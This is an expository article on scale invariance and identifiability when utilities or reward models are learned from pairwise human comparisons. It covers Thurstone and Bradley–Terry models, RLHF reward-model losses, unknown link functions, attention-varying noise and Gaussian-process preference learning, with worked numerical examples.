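# Scale invariance and identifiability when rewards are learned from pairwise human comparisons

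## Comparisons, hidden utilities and reward models

Preference learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that estimates how much people value things from the choices they make between them. The data are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two wines, two job offers or two chatbot answers and picks one. A model then gives each item a number so that items with higher numbers tend to be chosen. Psychologists began scaling judgements this way in the 1920s, and language model developers now use the same method to turn human opinion into a training signal.

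Comparisons only partly determine the fitted utilities. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value uniquely. Comparisons never identify a utility's zero point and often do not identify its unit. When people choose without noise, comparisons identify only the ranking.

### Choices without noise

Ana asks a language model how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. She gets two answers and picks the one that warns her against hot water. Researchers usually explain her choice by assuming that each answer has some worth to her, a number that nobody observes, and that she picks the answer with the larger number. This number is the answer's *latent utility*, and developers call it a *reward* when they use it to train a model.

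*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) defines a function $u$ as representing Ana's preference if, for every pair of items $a$ and $b$, she prefers $a$ to $b$ exactly when $u(a) > u(b)$. For a finite set of items, such a function exists if and only if she never prefers both $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $a$, and whenever $a$ is no better than $c$ and $c$ is no better than $b$, $a$ is no better than $b$. No such function exists if she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

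Where one such function exists, so do infinitely many others. Let $u$ represent Ana's preference, write $a \succ b$ for "she prefers $a$ to $b$", and let $g$ be any strictly increasing function. Then

$$a \succ b \iff u(a) > u(b) \iff g(u(a)) > g(u(b)).$$

By definition, $u(x) > u(y)$ exactly when $x$ is preferred to $y$. If $g$ is strictly increasing, $g(u(x)) > g(u(y))$ exactly when $u(x) > u(y)$, so $g(u)$ represents the same preference as $u$, and we cannot distinguish them using noise-free choices.

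Suppose three answers have utilities 1, 2 and 10. The step from the second answer to the third is eight times the step from the first to the second. Cubing the utilities gives 1, 8 and 1,000, and the ratio of the steps becomes about 142. Taking logarithms of the original numbers instead gives a ratio of about 2.3. All three sets of numbers predict the same choice in every pair. A change that preserves the order of the numbers, whatever else it alters, is called a *monotone transformation*. Economists call a utility *ordinal* if only its ranking is meaningful, and *cardinal* if the relative sizes of its differences are meaningful too.

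Two monotone transformations preserve more than cubing does. A *shift* adds one constant to all utilities, and a change of *scale* multiplies them all by one positive constant. Both leave the ratio of steps at eight, just as a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit keeps the ratio between two temperature differences. *Scale invariance* is the property that multiplying all utilities by a positive constant leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Noise-free choices have this property, but any other strictly increasing transformation also leaves their fit unchanged, so scale invariance alone does not imply that the data determine everything about the utilities except their unit.

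### Choices with noise

Real people do not choose this consistently. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that the same person gives different verdicts when comparing the same two weights or handwriting samples on different occasions. He concluded that the impression an item makes fluctuates around a most common value. In present-day notation, Ana perceives $u(a) + \varepsilon_a$ and $u(b) + \varepsilon_b$, where the $\varepsilon$ terms are fresh random noise on each occasion, and she picks whichever sum is larger. She therefore picks $a$ when $\varepsilon_b - \varepsilon_a$ is smaller than $u(a) - u(b)$. The distribution of the noise determines the *link function*, the increasing function that maps the difference in utility to the probability that she picks $a$.

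In the *Thurstone model*, also called the probit model, the noise on each item is normal. If the two noise terms are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, their difference has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and so

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u(a) - u(b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With a utility gap of 1 and $\sigma = 1$, Ana picks the better answer with probability $\Phi(0.707)$, about 76%. Thurstone used the relation in the other direction. In his simplest case, where all items have equally spread noise, he took the observed proportion of wins, looked up the matching point on the normal curve and multiplied by 1.4142 to get the gap. He set the origin at an item of his choosing and measured distances in units of the noise itself. He also denied that he was assuming anything about the mind of a single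 observer: he spaced the scale so that the fluctuations came out normal, and called the scale "at best an artificial construct".

The *Bradley–Terry model* has a different noise distribution. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Here the noise on each item follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a long right tail. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables of equal scale $s$ follows the logistic distribution, which gives

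$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(a) - u(b))/s}}.$$

Most users set $s = 1$. With a utility gap of 1, Ana then picks the better answer about 73% of the time (odds of 2.7 to 1).

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount a rationale for each kind of noise. An impression formed by averaging many small stimuli will be close to normally distributed, while one determined by the strongest stimulus will, for many kinds of stimulus, be close to Gumbel. Few researchers choose between the models on these grounds. The figures of 76% and 73% differ partly because Gumbel noise with $s = 1$ has a standard deviation of about 1.28, not 1. When each model is fitted separately, the two fits are usually very similar, as Hamilton and colleagues note.

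Whose noise the formula describes matters more. Thurstone had in mind a single observer whose judgments vary. Companies that collect comparisons of chatbot answers typically have many annotators, and each may see a given pair only once. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that the same two formulas follow if every annotator is perfectly consistent but has a personal bias towards each answer, so that all the randomness comes from who is asked. A 73% probability that one answer is preferred then means that 73% of annotators would always choose it, rather than that each annotator would choose it 73% of the time. Thurstone recognized that applying his model to groups required a further assumption. He thought it safe unless prejudices for or against some feature of the items split the group, and annotators may well be split in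 that way on contested questions.

### Reward models

A *reward model* is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores the response. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of its responses and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where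 a program can check the result. Human comparisons remain important for qualities like tone and helpfulness, which no program can check in that way.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a Bradley–Terry model in which a single shared function supplies the utility of every prompt–response pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling, where each response typically appears in only one comparison, with a public leaderboard that uses the same formula to rank chatbots by human votes. The leaderboard had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. One comparison is too little data to estimate a separate utility for each response, so the reward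 model needs the shared function to apply what it has learned from similar text.

To fit the network, developers minimise a loss that follows directly from the Bradley–Terry formula. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y^{+}$ the response the annotator chose, $y^{-}$ the one the annotator rejected, and $r$ the score. The loss on that comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

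$$\text{loss} = \log\!\left(1 + e^{-\left(r(x,\,y^{+}) \,-\, r(x,\,y^{-})\right)}\right).$$

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the other, and rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 7 and 6 produce the same loss, 0.31, as scores of −93 and −94. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing any probability or loss. Such comparisons therefore provide no evidence that an answer about wine stains with a score of 7 is better than a poem with a score of 2. Fang and colleagues explain that in classical uses of the model, analysts fix the constant by convention, making the utilities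 sum to zero or giving one item the value zero. Doubling every score does change this loss, because the formula holds the noise at $s = 1$.

### Uncertainty about a value and about an order

A few dozen comparisons leave much uncertainty about the utilities, beyond the transformations that no amount of data can rule out. Bayesian methods represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the utilities. The *prior* is the distribution before seeing the data. Combining it with the probability of the observed choices given the utilities yields the *posterior*, the distribution after seeing the data.

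A *Gaussian process* is a prior over functions that treats the utilities of any finite set of items as jointly normal. Its kernel, a function of two items, sets how closely their utilities vary together, and the kernel's *output scale* parameter sets how widely the function's values vary. Benavoli and Azzimonti favour Gaussian processes for preferences partly because these models have few parameters to tune and so work with small datasets.

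A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each weight. Each draw from that distribution is a complete network with its own utility function, and the spread among the draws expresses the uncertainty.

Training an *ensemble* is a related method that takes less computation. Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. They don't have to specify a prior, though the architecture and training procedure partly act as one.

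All three methods produce numbers that look like measures of confidence, and the natural test of them is calibration. Predictions are *calibrated* if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies: among all the pairs where a model gives the first answer a 70% chance, people should pick the first answer about 70% of the time. A calibrated model can still be useless. For example, if annotators see each pair in random order, a model that always answers 50% is calibrated but gives no information about which answer people prefer. Checking calibration also requires observed outcomes. We can observe choices but not utilities, so we can't check a 95% interval for Ana's utility this way.

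It is easy to confuse two questions about that posterior: what the utility of answer A is, and whether it is higher than the utility of B. Suppose the posteriors for the two utilities are independent and normal, with mean 2 for A, mean 1 for B, and a standard deviation of 0.71 for each. The difference $u(A) - u(B)$ then has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so A is the better answer with probability 84%. Multiplying every utility by ten raises the standard deviation for A to 7.1 and multiplies its variance by 100. The difference now has mean 10 and standard deviation 10, but the probability that A is better is still 84%, because $10\,u(A)$ exceeds $10\,u(B)$ in exactly those draws from the posterior in which $u(A)$ exceeds $u(B)$. For the same reason, any strictly increasing transformation of the utilities leaves this probability unchanged.

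Reward models can disagree widely about an answer's score while agreeing on which answer is better, and the reverse is also possible. For example, an ensemble of three reward models might score answer A at 2, 5 and 9, and answer B at 1, 4 and 8. The scores for A range over seven points, but every model puts A exactly one point above B. The models differ only by a constant shift, which does not affect the loss. If they instead scored A at 5.01, 4.99 and 5.00, and B at 5.00, 5.00 and 5.01, the spread would be tiny but the models would disagree about which answer is better. Using the spread of scores to decide which pair to send back to annotators would therefore select the first pair, even though only the second pair's order is in doubt.

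A researcher can be certain which option has the higher utility and still be unsure which one Ana will pick next. Even if the researcher knew that A's utility was exactly 1 higher than B's, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that Ana picks B about 27% of the time. More comparisons reduce the uncertainty about which utility is larger, but not the randomness in Ana's choices.

The part of a utility that comparisons leave undetermined matters more for some uses than for others. Picking the best of five drafts requires only their order, so Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only be correct up to a monotone transformation. Their argument is sound for picking from a list, but it is weaker when someone averages rewards over prompts, weighs a reward against a penalty, or treats the variance of a score as a measure of uncertainty, because all of these depend on the sizes of the numbers.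 A model's confidence can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to identification, such as a poor approximation to the posterior, and setting the unit of the utility will not correct that. The practical questions for any particular model and dataset are therefore what the comparisons leave undetermined, when that does harm, and what additional data or assumptions can determine it.

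## Three answers compared a hundred times: what choice frequencies can fix

Suppose a language model gives Ana three answers, A, B and C, to a question about her tablecloth. She compares A with B 100 times, spaced far enough apart that she forgets her earlier choices, and picks A 73 times. She also compares B with C 100 times and picks B 73 times. She never compares A with C.

Without noise she would have picked the same answer every time. The 27 verdicts for the other answer in each set are informative, because a pair that splits 73 to 27 is probably further apart in utility than one that splits 55 to 45. Turning these splits into utilities requires an assumption about the noise.

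### From frequencies to gaps

To recover a gap in utility, we run the link function backwards. In the Bradley–Terry model with $s = 1$, the gap is the logarithm of the odds:

$$u(A) - u(B) = \log\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 0.99.$$

The gap between B and C is the same, so A lies 1.99 above C. Ana never compared A with C, but putting 1.99 back into the link predicts that she would pick A 88% of the time.

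A normal link assumes that the difference between the two noise terms has a standard normal distribution. Each gap is then 0.61, the point below which 73% of that distribution lies. This puts A 1.23 above C, and Ana's predicted rate of choosing A over C is 89%. The logistic gaps are about 60% larger, but the predictions differ by only one percentage point. Ana would have to compare A with C about 4,000 times to tell the two models apart, even if we already knew the other two frequencies exactly.

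Now double the assumed noise. With $s = 2$, the Bradley–Terry formula halves every gap before applying the logistic function, so it takes a gap of 1.99 to produce a frequency of 73%. A now lies 3.98 above C, and the prediction is

$$P(A \succ C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3.98/2}} \approx 0.88,$$

as before. Doubling the standard deviation of the normal noise likewise doubles those gaps to 1.23 and leaves the prediction at 89%. Only the ratio of gap to noise affects the choices. No number of comparisons can show whether Ana has large utilities and a lot of noise or small utilities and little noise.

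Sampling error is a separate problem, which more data reduces. With 100 comparisons, a 95% interval for the logistic gap between A and B runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. With 10,000 comparisons and the same choice rate, it would run from 0.95 to 1.04, but both intervals still assume $s = 1$.

The arbitrary choice of zero also affects how uncertain a utility appears. The standard error of A's utility is 0.32 if we set C's utility to zero, 0.23 if we set B's to zero, and 0.17 if we make the three utilities sum to zero. The standard error of the gap between A and B is 0.23 in all three cases. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) prove in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* that the sum-to-zero convention gives the smallest total variance across items. They also find that a poorly chosen reference item can make the estimates for all the other items more uncertain.

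### What each assumption leaves open

The table shows what unlimited comparisons cannot determine about the utilities under different assumptions about the noise. Its last column gives another set of utilities for A, B and C that fits as well as 2, 1 and 0. For the noise-free case, suppose Ana always picks A over B and B over C.

| Assumption about the choices | What stays open | Fits as well as 2, 1, 0 |
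|---|---|---|
| No noise | Everything except the ranking | 500, 1, 0 |
| Known link, known noise size | Shift | 102, 101, 100 |
| Known link, unknown noise size | Shift and scale | 20, 10, 0 |
| Unknown link shared by all pairs, with options at every intermediate level | Shift and scale | 20, 10, 0 |
| Unknown link shared by all pairs, with few options | Shift, scale and some ratios between gaps | 20, 10, 0 |
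| Noise size free to differ for each pair | Everything except which answer in each compared pair is better | 500, 1, 0 |
| Noise size and a lean towards one answer both free for each pair | Everything | 0, 1, 2 |

Noise-free choices determine utilities only up to a monotone transformation, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model to choice frequencies narrows them further. Squaring the utilities 2, 1 and 0 gives 4, 1 and 0, which preserves the ranking but raises the predicted probability that Ana picks A over B to 95%. Her 73 picks of A out of 100 would then be about 900 billion times less probable than under the original utilities.

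The unit is also missing unless we know the noise scale $s$. Setting $s = 1$ makes the fitted scores unique up to a shift, but this is only a convention unless someone has measured the noise. Without that measurement, a fitted gap of 0.99 means that Ana's utilities differ by 0.99 times her unknown noise scale.

A measured feature of the items can provide a unit for utility. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) treats comparisons in which utility depends partly on such features. Multiplying the utilities, the feature weights and the noise by the same positive constant changes no choice, so researchers commonly fix the scale by setting the weight of one continuous feature to 1. If that feature is a discount in dollars, the utilities are also in dollars. But the feature has to vary in the right range. Suppose the two items' discounts always differ by 2 to 5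 dollars, in either direction, while the remaining utility gaps are below 1 dollar and the noise is small. The discount then determines every choice, so the choices don't reveal the size of the other gaps.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) write in *ResponseRank* that binary choices convey only the direction of a preference. This is true of a single choice, but a hundred choices between the same two answers also carry information about the preference's strength, provided we know the link function. Reward models are rarely trained on a hundred choices per pair, so, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, standard RLHF relies entirely on the model generalising between comparisons to learn strength.

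### An unknown link

Suppose we know that the link is the same for every pair but don't know its shape. Ana's choices are an easy case because she chose A over B as often as she chose B over C. Equal frequencies mean equal gaps under any shared link, so B lies halfway between A and C.

If she had instead picked B over C 95 times out of 100, and A over C 98 times, we would know much less. A logistic link would make the gap between B and C 2.96 times as large as the gap between A and B, and a normal link would make it 2.68 times as large. Without knowing the link, we could say only that the gap between B and C is larger. Any ratio above 1 would fit, even 100, because we could always draw an increasing curve through 73%, 95% and 98% at the required gaps.

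More answers would narrow the range. Suppose Ana picks B over a new answer D 73% of the time, and D over another answer E 73% of the time. She still prefers E to C, but picks it less than 73% of the time. Each 73% step is as large as the gap between A and B, so the gap between B and C is between two and three times that size, whatever the link. Smaller steps, such as 55%, would give a finer measurement.

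The economist Gérard Debreu proved a general theorem about this in "Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility" (1958). Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, restates its two conditions. The *quadruple condition* requires that, for any four options,

$$P(a \succ b) \ge P(a' \succ b') \iff P(a \succ a') \ge P(b \succ b').$$

This must hold if choice probabilities rise with utility differences, because $u(a) - u(b) \ge u(a') - u(b')$ and $u(a) - u(a') \ge u(b) - u(b')$ are the same inequality rearranged. The other condition, *solvability*, requires enough options. If $a$ beats $b$ at least 70% of the time and $a$ beats $c$ at most 70% of the time, there must be an option that $a$ beats exactly 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other probability strictly between 0 and 1.

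Debreu showed that if both conditions hold, there is a utility function for which a larger gap always means a higher choice probability. *Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty* (Dagsvik, 2006) extends the result and states that the utilities are unique up to shift and scale, and the link is unique up to a matching change of scale.

Three fixed answers cannot satisfy solvability, whereas sets of lotteries can, because their probabilities can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Ryan notes that such a utility function can exist without solvability, but also that Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition alone does not guarantee one. A developer could write intermediate answers, but would have to collect enough repeated comparisons of each to find those chosen at the right frequencies. Most developers assume a logistic link instead, so the ratios between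 their reward gaps depend partly on that assumption.

### Noise that differs from pair to pair

A link shared by all pairs is a strong assumption. Ryan describes a major limitation of such models, which arises because people rarely choose an option when another plainly dominates it. For example, nearly everyone would prefer a good answer to a copy of it with a typo, although the typo hardly affects what the answer is worth. Under a shared link, this near-unanimity would imply a very large gap in utility.

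The reverse can also happen. An answer may contain a serious error that few readers notice, so that people choose almost evenly between it and a correct answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models both cases with the equation

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j),$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the log odds that a person picks answer $i$ over answer $j$. The reward $R$ is the value the person would assign after taking in all the relevant information. The attention multiplier $\beta_{ij}$, which is never negative, says how strongly the difference in reward affects the choice. The default $\eta_{ij}$ is a lean towards one answer for other reasons, such as its position on the screen or its length.

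If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the Bradley–Terry scores are the rewards multiplied by $\beta$. This is the ordinary problem of an unknown unit, with $\beta$ in place of $1/s$. Xing proves that if $\beta$ and $\eta$ can differ for each pair, choice probabilities are not enough to determine reward, attention and defaults separately.

If we round the log odds for both of Ana's pairs to 1 and assume there are no defaults, rewards of 10, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit her choices when attention is 1/9 for A against B and 1 for B against C. On this reading, A is far better than B, but Ana finds the difference hard to see. Any other rewards that put A above B and B above C also fit, with suitable attention, so we learn nothing more from her frequencies than that she usually picks A over B and B over C.

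If the model includes defaults, Ana's choices don't even determine how the answers rank. Suppose the rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so that she usually picks the worse answer. If attention is 1 throughout, a default of 2 towards A over B and another of 2 towards B over C reproduce her choices exactly. She could have these defaults because she favours longer answers, with A the longest and C the shortest. In general, we can choose any rewards and attention multipliers, then set each default so that the model matches her choices.

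Xing concludes that developers cannot recover the rewards just by using a larger network, a Bayesian prior or more comparisons of the same kind. A prior would favour some of these explanations over others, but the data could never correct it. The proposition is a worst case, though, because it lets attention and defaults take any value for every pair. Developers can do better if they can justify restricting those values. For instance, showing each pair in random order makes a bias towards the first answer cancel out on average.

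There is some direct evidence that the effective noise varies. Xing reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gaps are known. The slope relating the gap to the log odds ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. The task tests perception rather than preference, and the slope varies between people rather than between pairs. But if different annotators label different pairs, variation between annotators becomes variation between pairs. Separating gap from noise requires either a restriction or a measurement from outside the choices, such as response time. This also applies to models that learn a variance for each answer.

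### When no scores fit the choices

Ana has not yet compared A with C. If she does, her choices may contradict the Bradley–Terry model, which requires the log odds for A over C to equal the sum of the log odds for A over B and for B over C. Xing proves that scores matching every choice probability exist exactly when the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. If Ana's long-run frequency for A over C were also 73%, the sum around the loop would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no scores would match all three frequencies.

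The model will still produce scores, but they can be misleading. In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Because attention differs between pairs, people pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. In every pair, the majority picks the item with the higher reward. But with 100 comparisons of each pair, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.99 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first. This happens because, when every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank items by their total wins, and B has 128 wins to A's 120.

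In such cases, training finds the scores of the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows this by rewriting the usual loss as a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probability and the model's. This divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

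Because of the weights, the result depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If people had compared B with C only ten times, at the same 88% rate, the fitted scores for A and B would be about 0.54 and 0.26, and A would come first even though nobody's preferences had changed.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested the result on synthetic choices among 16 items. They generated one dataset from a Bradley–Terry model and another from choice probabilities that no Bradley–Terry model can match. They chose the two so that the same Bradley–Terry scores fit both best. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were near those best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first dataset and 6.6 for the second. More data had brought the second model closer to the best-fitting scores, but those scores did not describe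 the choices correctly.

On real data the misfit may be small. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes between 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no scores could represent it, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a Bradley–Terry model was true. The difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.008$), but $p$ rises to 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side. The best scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. Xing notes that cycles can also come from pooling different prompts and voters, so the votes don't establish that attention is the cause. They are also weak evidence about comparisons where one answer has a hidden flaw, which is where Xing's argument matters most.

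### Unanimous and missing comparisons

Even if the Bradley–Terry model is true, the data may not yield a usable estimate. Suppose Ana picks A over B 100 times out of 100. The loss on these comparisons is $100\log(1 + e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap. It is about 0.67 at a gap of 5 and 0.005 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Her choices give a lower limit, because a gap below about 3.5 would produce a unanimous result less than 5% of the time, but no upper limit. A prior would make the estimate finite, but it would also largely determine the estimate's size.

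In many reward-model datasets, only one annotator sees each pair, so every pair is unanimous. A network flexible enough to rank every training pair correctly could keep lowering its loss indefinitely by multiplying all its scores by an ever larger constant. In practice, training stops or a penalty on large weights limits the scores, so their size partly reflects when the developer stopped training.

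If no chain of comparisons links two groups of items, the rewards in each group can be shifted by a separate constant without changing the predicted choice frequencies. The same is true of answers to different prompts. Suppose Ana also compares two poems, D and E, with each other but never with the tablecloth answers, and picks D 73% of the time. We can't tell from her choices whether D is better than A.

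In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford gave a condition that covers both problems. As Wu and colleagues state it, however we divide the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. Ford proved that, once we fix the zero, finite and unique Bradley–Terry estimates exist if and only if this condition holds.

Connecting the items by comparisons doesn't guarantee finite estimates, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. If Ana compares D with A once and picks D, the poems are connected to the tablecloth answers but have never lost to them, so the estimated gap between the groups is infinite. If A then beat D once, the gap would be finite. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a simple procedure, based on graph theory, for analysing an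 experiment even when some of the estimates don't exist. With unlimited noisy comparisons, both items in every compared pair eventually win, so connection alone is enough.

*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) shows that when utility is a weighted sum of features, the model can remain identified without some of these links, even if the comparisons fall into separate groups, because the same weights apply to every item. For example, if the tablecloth comparisons determine how much Ana values brevity and accuracy, those weights can also be used to score the poems. But if a feature always has the same value for both items in a compared pair, it cancels out, and the comparisons can't determine its weight. "Being a poem" would be such a feature here. A reward model will still score D above or below A, but the comparisons don't show whether that ranking is right.

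Pukdee and colleagues measure the degree of connectivity, which is low if two score functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons while differing substantially on the test responses. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the same general-purpose set. The two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had the lowest connectivity, and models trained on them were 74% and 75% accurate. Models trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity, reached 78%. Models trained on UltraFeedback, the source of the test set, did best at 82%. UltraFeedback had lower connectivity than SHP but larger score gaps. Four datasets are too few to separate these influences well, and the dataset with the lowest connectivity gave slightly better accuracy than the one with the next lowest.

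### When the missing zero changes the best behaviour

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless when someone picks between answers to one prompt. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a setting where it is not. An agent takes many steps and earns a reward at each one. People compare short segments of its behaviour, and in the usual model the difference between the segments' total rewards determines the choice probability. If both segments have the same number of steps, a constant added to every step's reward cancels out.

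Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Walking straight there in 3 steps earns −3 and wandering for 10 steps earns −10, so the agent should go straight there. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the totals become 3 and 10, and the agent does best by avoiding the goal for as long as it can. Both rewards fit comparisons between segments of the same length equally well. If every episode lasted 10 steps, the change would add 20 to every total and the best behaviour would stay the same.

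Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers commonly force all tasks to have a fixed length. In their tasks of varying length, rewards learned with the usual model performed catastrophically until the researchers applied a stopgap correction. They also note that the best-known language model applications treat a whole response as one step. Each response then receives the constant once, however long it is. The problem would return if developers added up scores for each turn of a conversation and the model could influence the number of turns.

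Noise-free comparisons leave more than the shift undetermined, and this extra ambiguity can also change which behaviour is best. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points. The risky action earns 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, and −0.5 if it is 9. In both cases, people who compare outcomes without noise rank the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, so their choices can't show which action is better. Noisy choices with a known link could settle it, as could comparing the two actions directly instead of their outcomes.

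Knox and colleagues propose a different model, in which people judge a segment by its *regret*, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. Adding a constant to the reward can change which decisions are best, so it can also change these preferences. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine which behaviour is best, with or without noise. This result is weaker than identifying the rewards themselves, but enough for choosing how to act. The result depends on people recognising good decisions, and Knox and colleagues accept that people will do this less well where they lack expertise.

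## A Gaussian process fitted to one person's comparisons

A Gaussian process treats the utilities of similar items as correlated, so comparisons of some items help to predict choices between others. Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate this with room temperatures. They simulate a person, Alice, who has three favourite temperatures, one each for exercising, working and relaxing, and who always picks the option with the higher utility. They use her answers for 19 pairs of whole-degree temperatures between 10 and 25°C to predict whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. None of the pairs includes 17 or 18 degrees.

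### A prior cut off by the answers

The prior has mean zero, and its kernel gives the covariance between the utilities of two temperatures $x$ and $x'$:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_k^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The output scale $\sigma_k^2$ is the prior variance of each utility. The *lengthscale* $\ell$ controls how quickly the correlation between two utilities falls as the temperatures move apart. Benavoli and Azzimonti set $\sigma_k^2 = 1$ and $\ell = 1.5$ degrees. The utilities of two temperatures one degree apart then have a correlation of 0.80, which falls to 0.41 at two degrees apart and 0.03 at four. A comparison involving 19 degrees therefore gives quite a lot of information about the utility of 18 degrees, but one involving 14 degrees gives very little.

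Each answer rules out every utility function that contradicts it. The posterior is the prior restricted to the functions that remain:

$$p(u \mid D) = \frac{N(u;\, 0, K)}{P(C)} \quad \text{if } u \in C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $D$ is the set of answers, $K$ is the matrix of prior covariances, $C$ is the set of utilities that agree with every answer, and $P(C)$ is the prior probability of that set. The distribution is a *truncated normal*, which is a normal distribution with parts cut off.

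The posterior mean has no simple formula, so Benavoli and Azzimonti estimated it from 60,000 samples. Each step of their sampler starts from a utility function that fits all of Alice's answers and draws a second function from the prior. The sampler then computes which points on an ellipse through the two functions also fit the answers and picks one of those at random, so it never has to discard a draw.

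After 19 comparisons, the posterior for $u(20) - u(18)$ has mass on both sides of zero, so it is unclear whether Alice prefers 20 to 18. After 40 comparisons, still none of them between 20 and 18, the probability that she prefers 20 is close to 1, which matches her simulated utility function. This example covers one pair and one simulated person, so it does not measure how well the method works in general.

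### Why noise-free answers cannot set the output scale

If a utility function fits a set of noise-free answers, so does every positive multiple of it. $C$ is therefore a *cone*, meaning that if it contains a point, it contains the whole ray from the origin through that point.

Now write $u = \sigma_k z$, where $z$ is a draw from the same Gaussian process with an output scale of 1. Because $C$ is a cone, $\sigma_k z$ lies in it exactly when $z$ does, and so

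$$P(D \mid \sigma_k) = P(\sigma_k z \in C) = P(z \in C).$$

The right-hand side does not contain $\sigma_k$. Alice's answers are equally probable under every output scale, and Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\sigma_k \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \sigma_k)\, p(\sigma_k)}{P(D)} = p(\sigma_k).$$

The posterior on the output scale is the same as the prior, whether Alice has answered 19 questions or a million, so Benavoli and Azzimonti set the scale to 1.

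Unlike $\sigma_k$, the lengthscale affects how probable each preference order is under the prior. Suppose Alice prefers 16 degrees to both 15 and 17. The prior probability of such a peak is about 17% if the lengthscale is 1.5 degrees and about 5% if it is 5 degrees, whatever the value of $\sigma_k$. Her answers are therefore evidence for the shorter lengthscale. Benavoli and Azzimonti fix the lengthscale in this example, but their general method picks the value that makes the answers most probable.

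They explain the missing output scale by the fact that any increasing transformation preserves the ranking, whereas the cone argument needs only multiplication by a positive constant. Cubing is an increasing transformation, but the cube of a Gaussian process is not a Gaussian process, so the prior gives different weight to a function and its cube. The comparisons determine only the ranking, and the prior gives some functions with that ranking more weight than others. If one step in utility is twice another on the fitted curve, that ratio comes partly from the choice of a Gaussian process.

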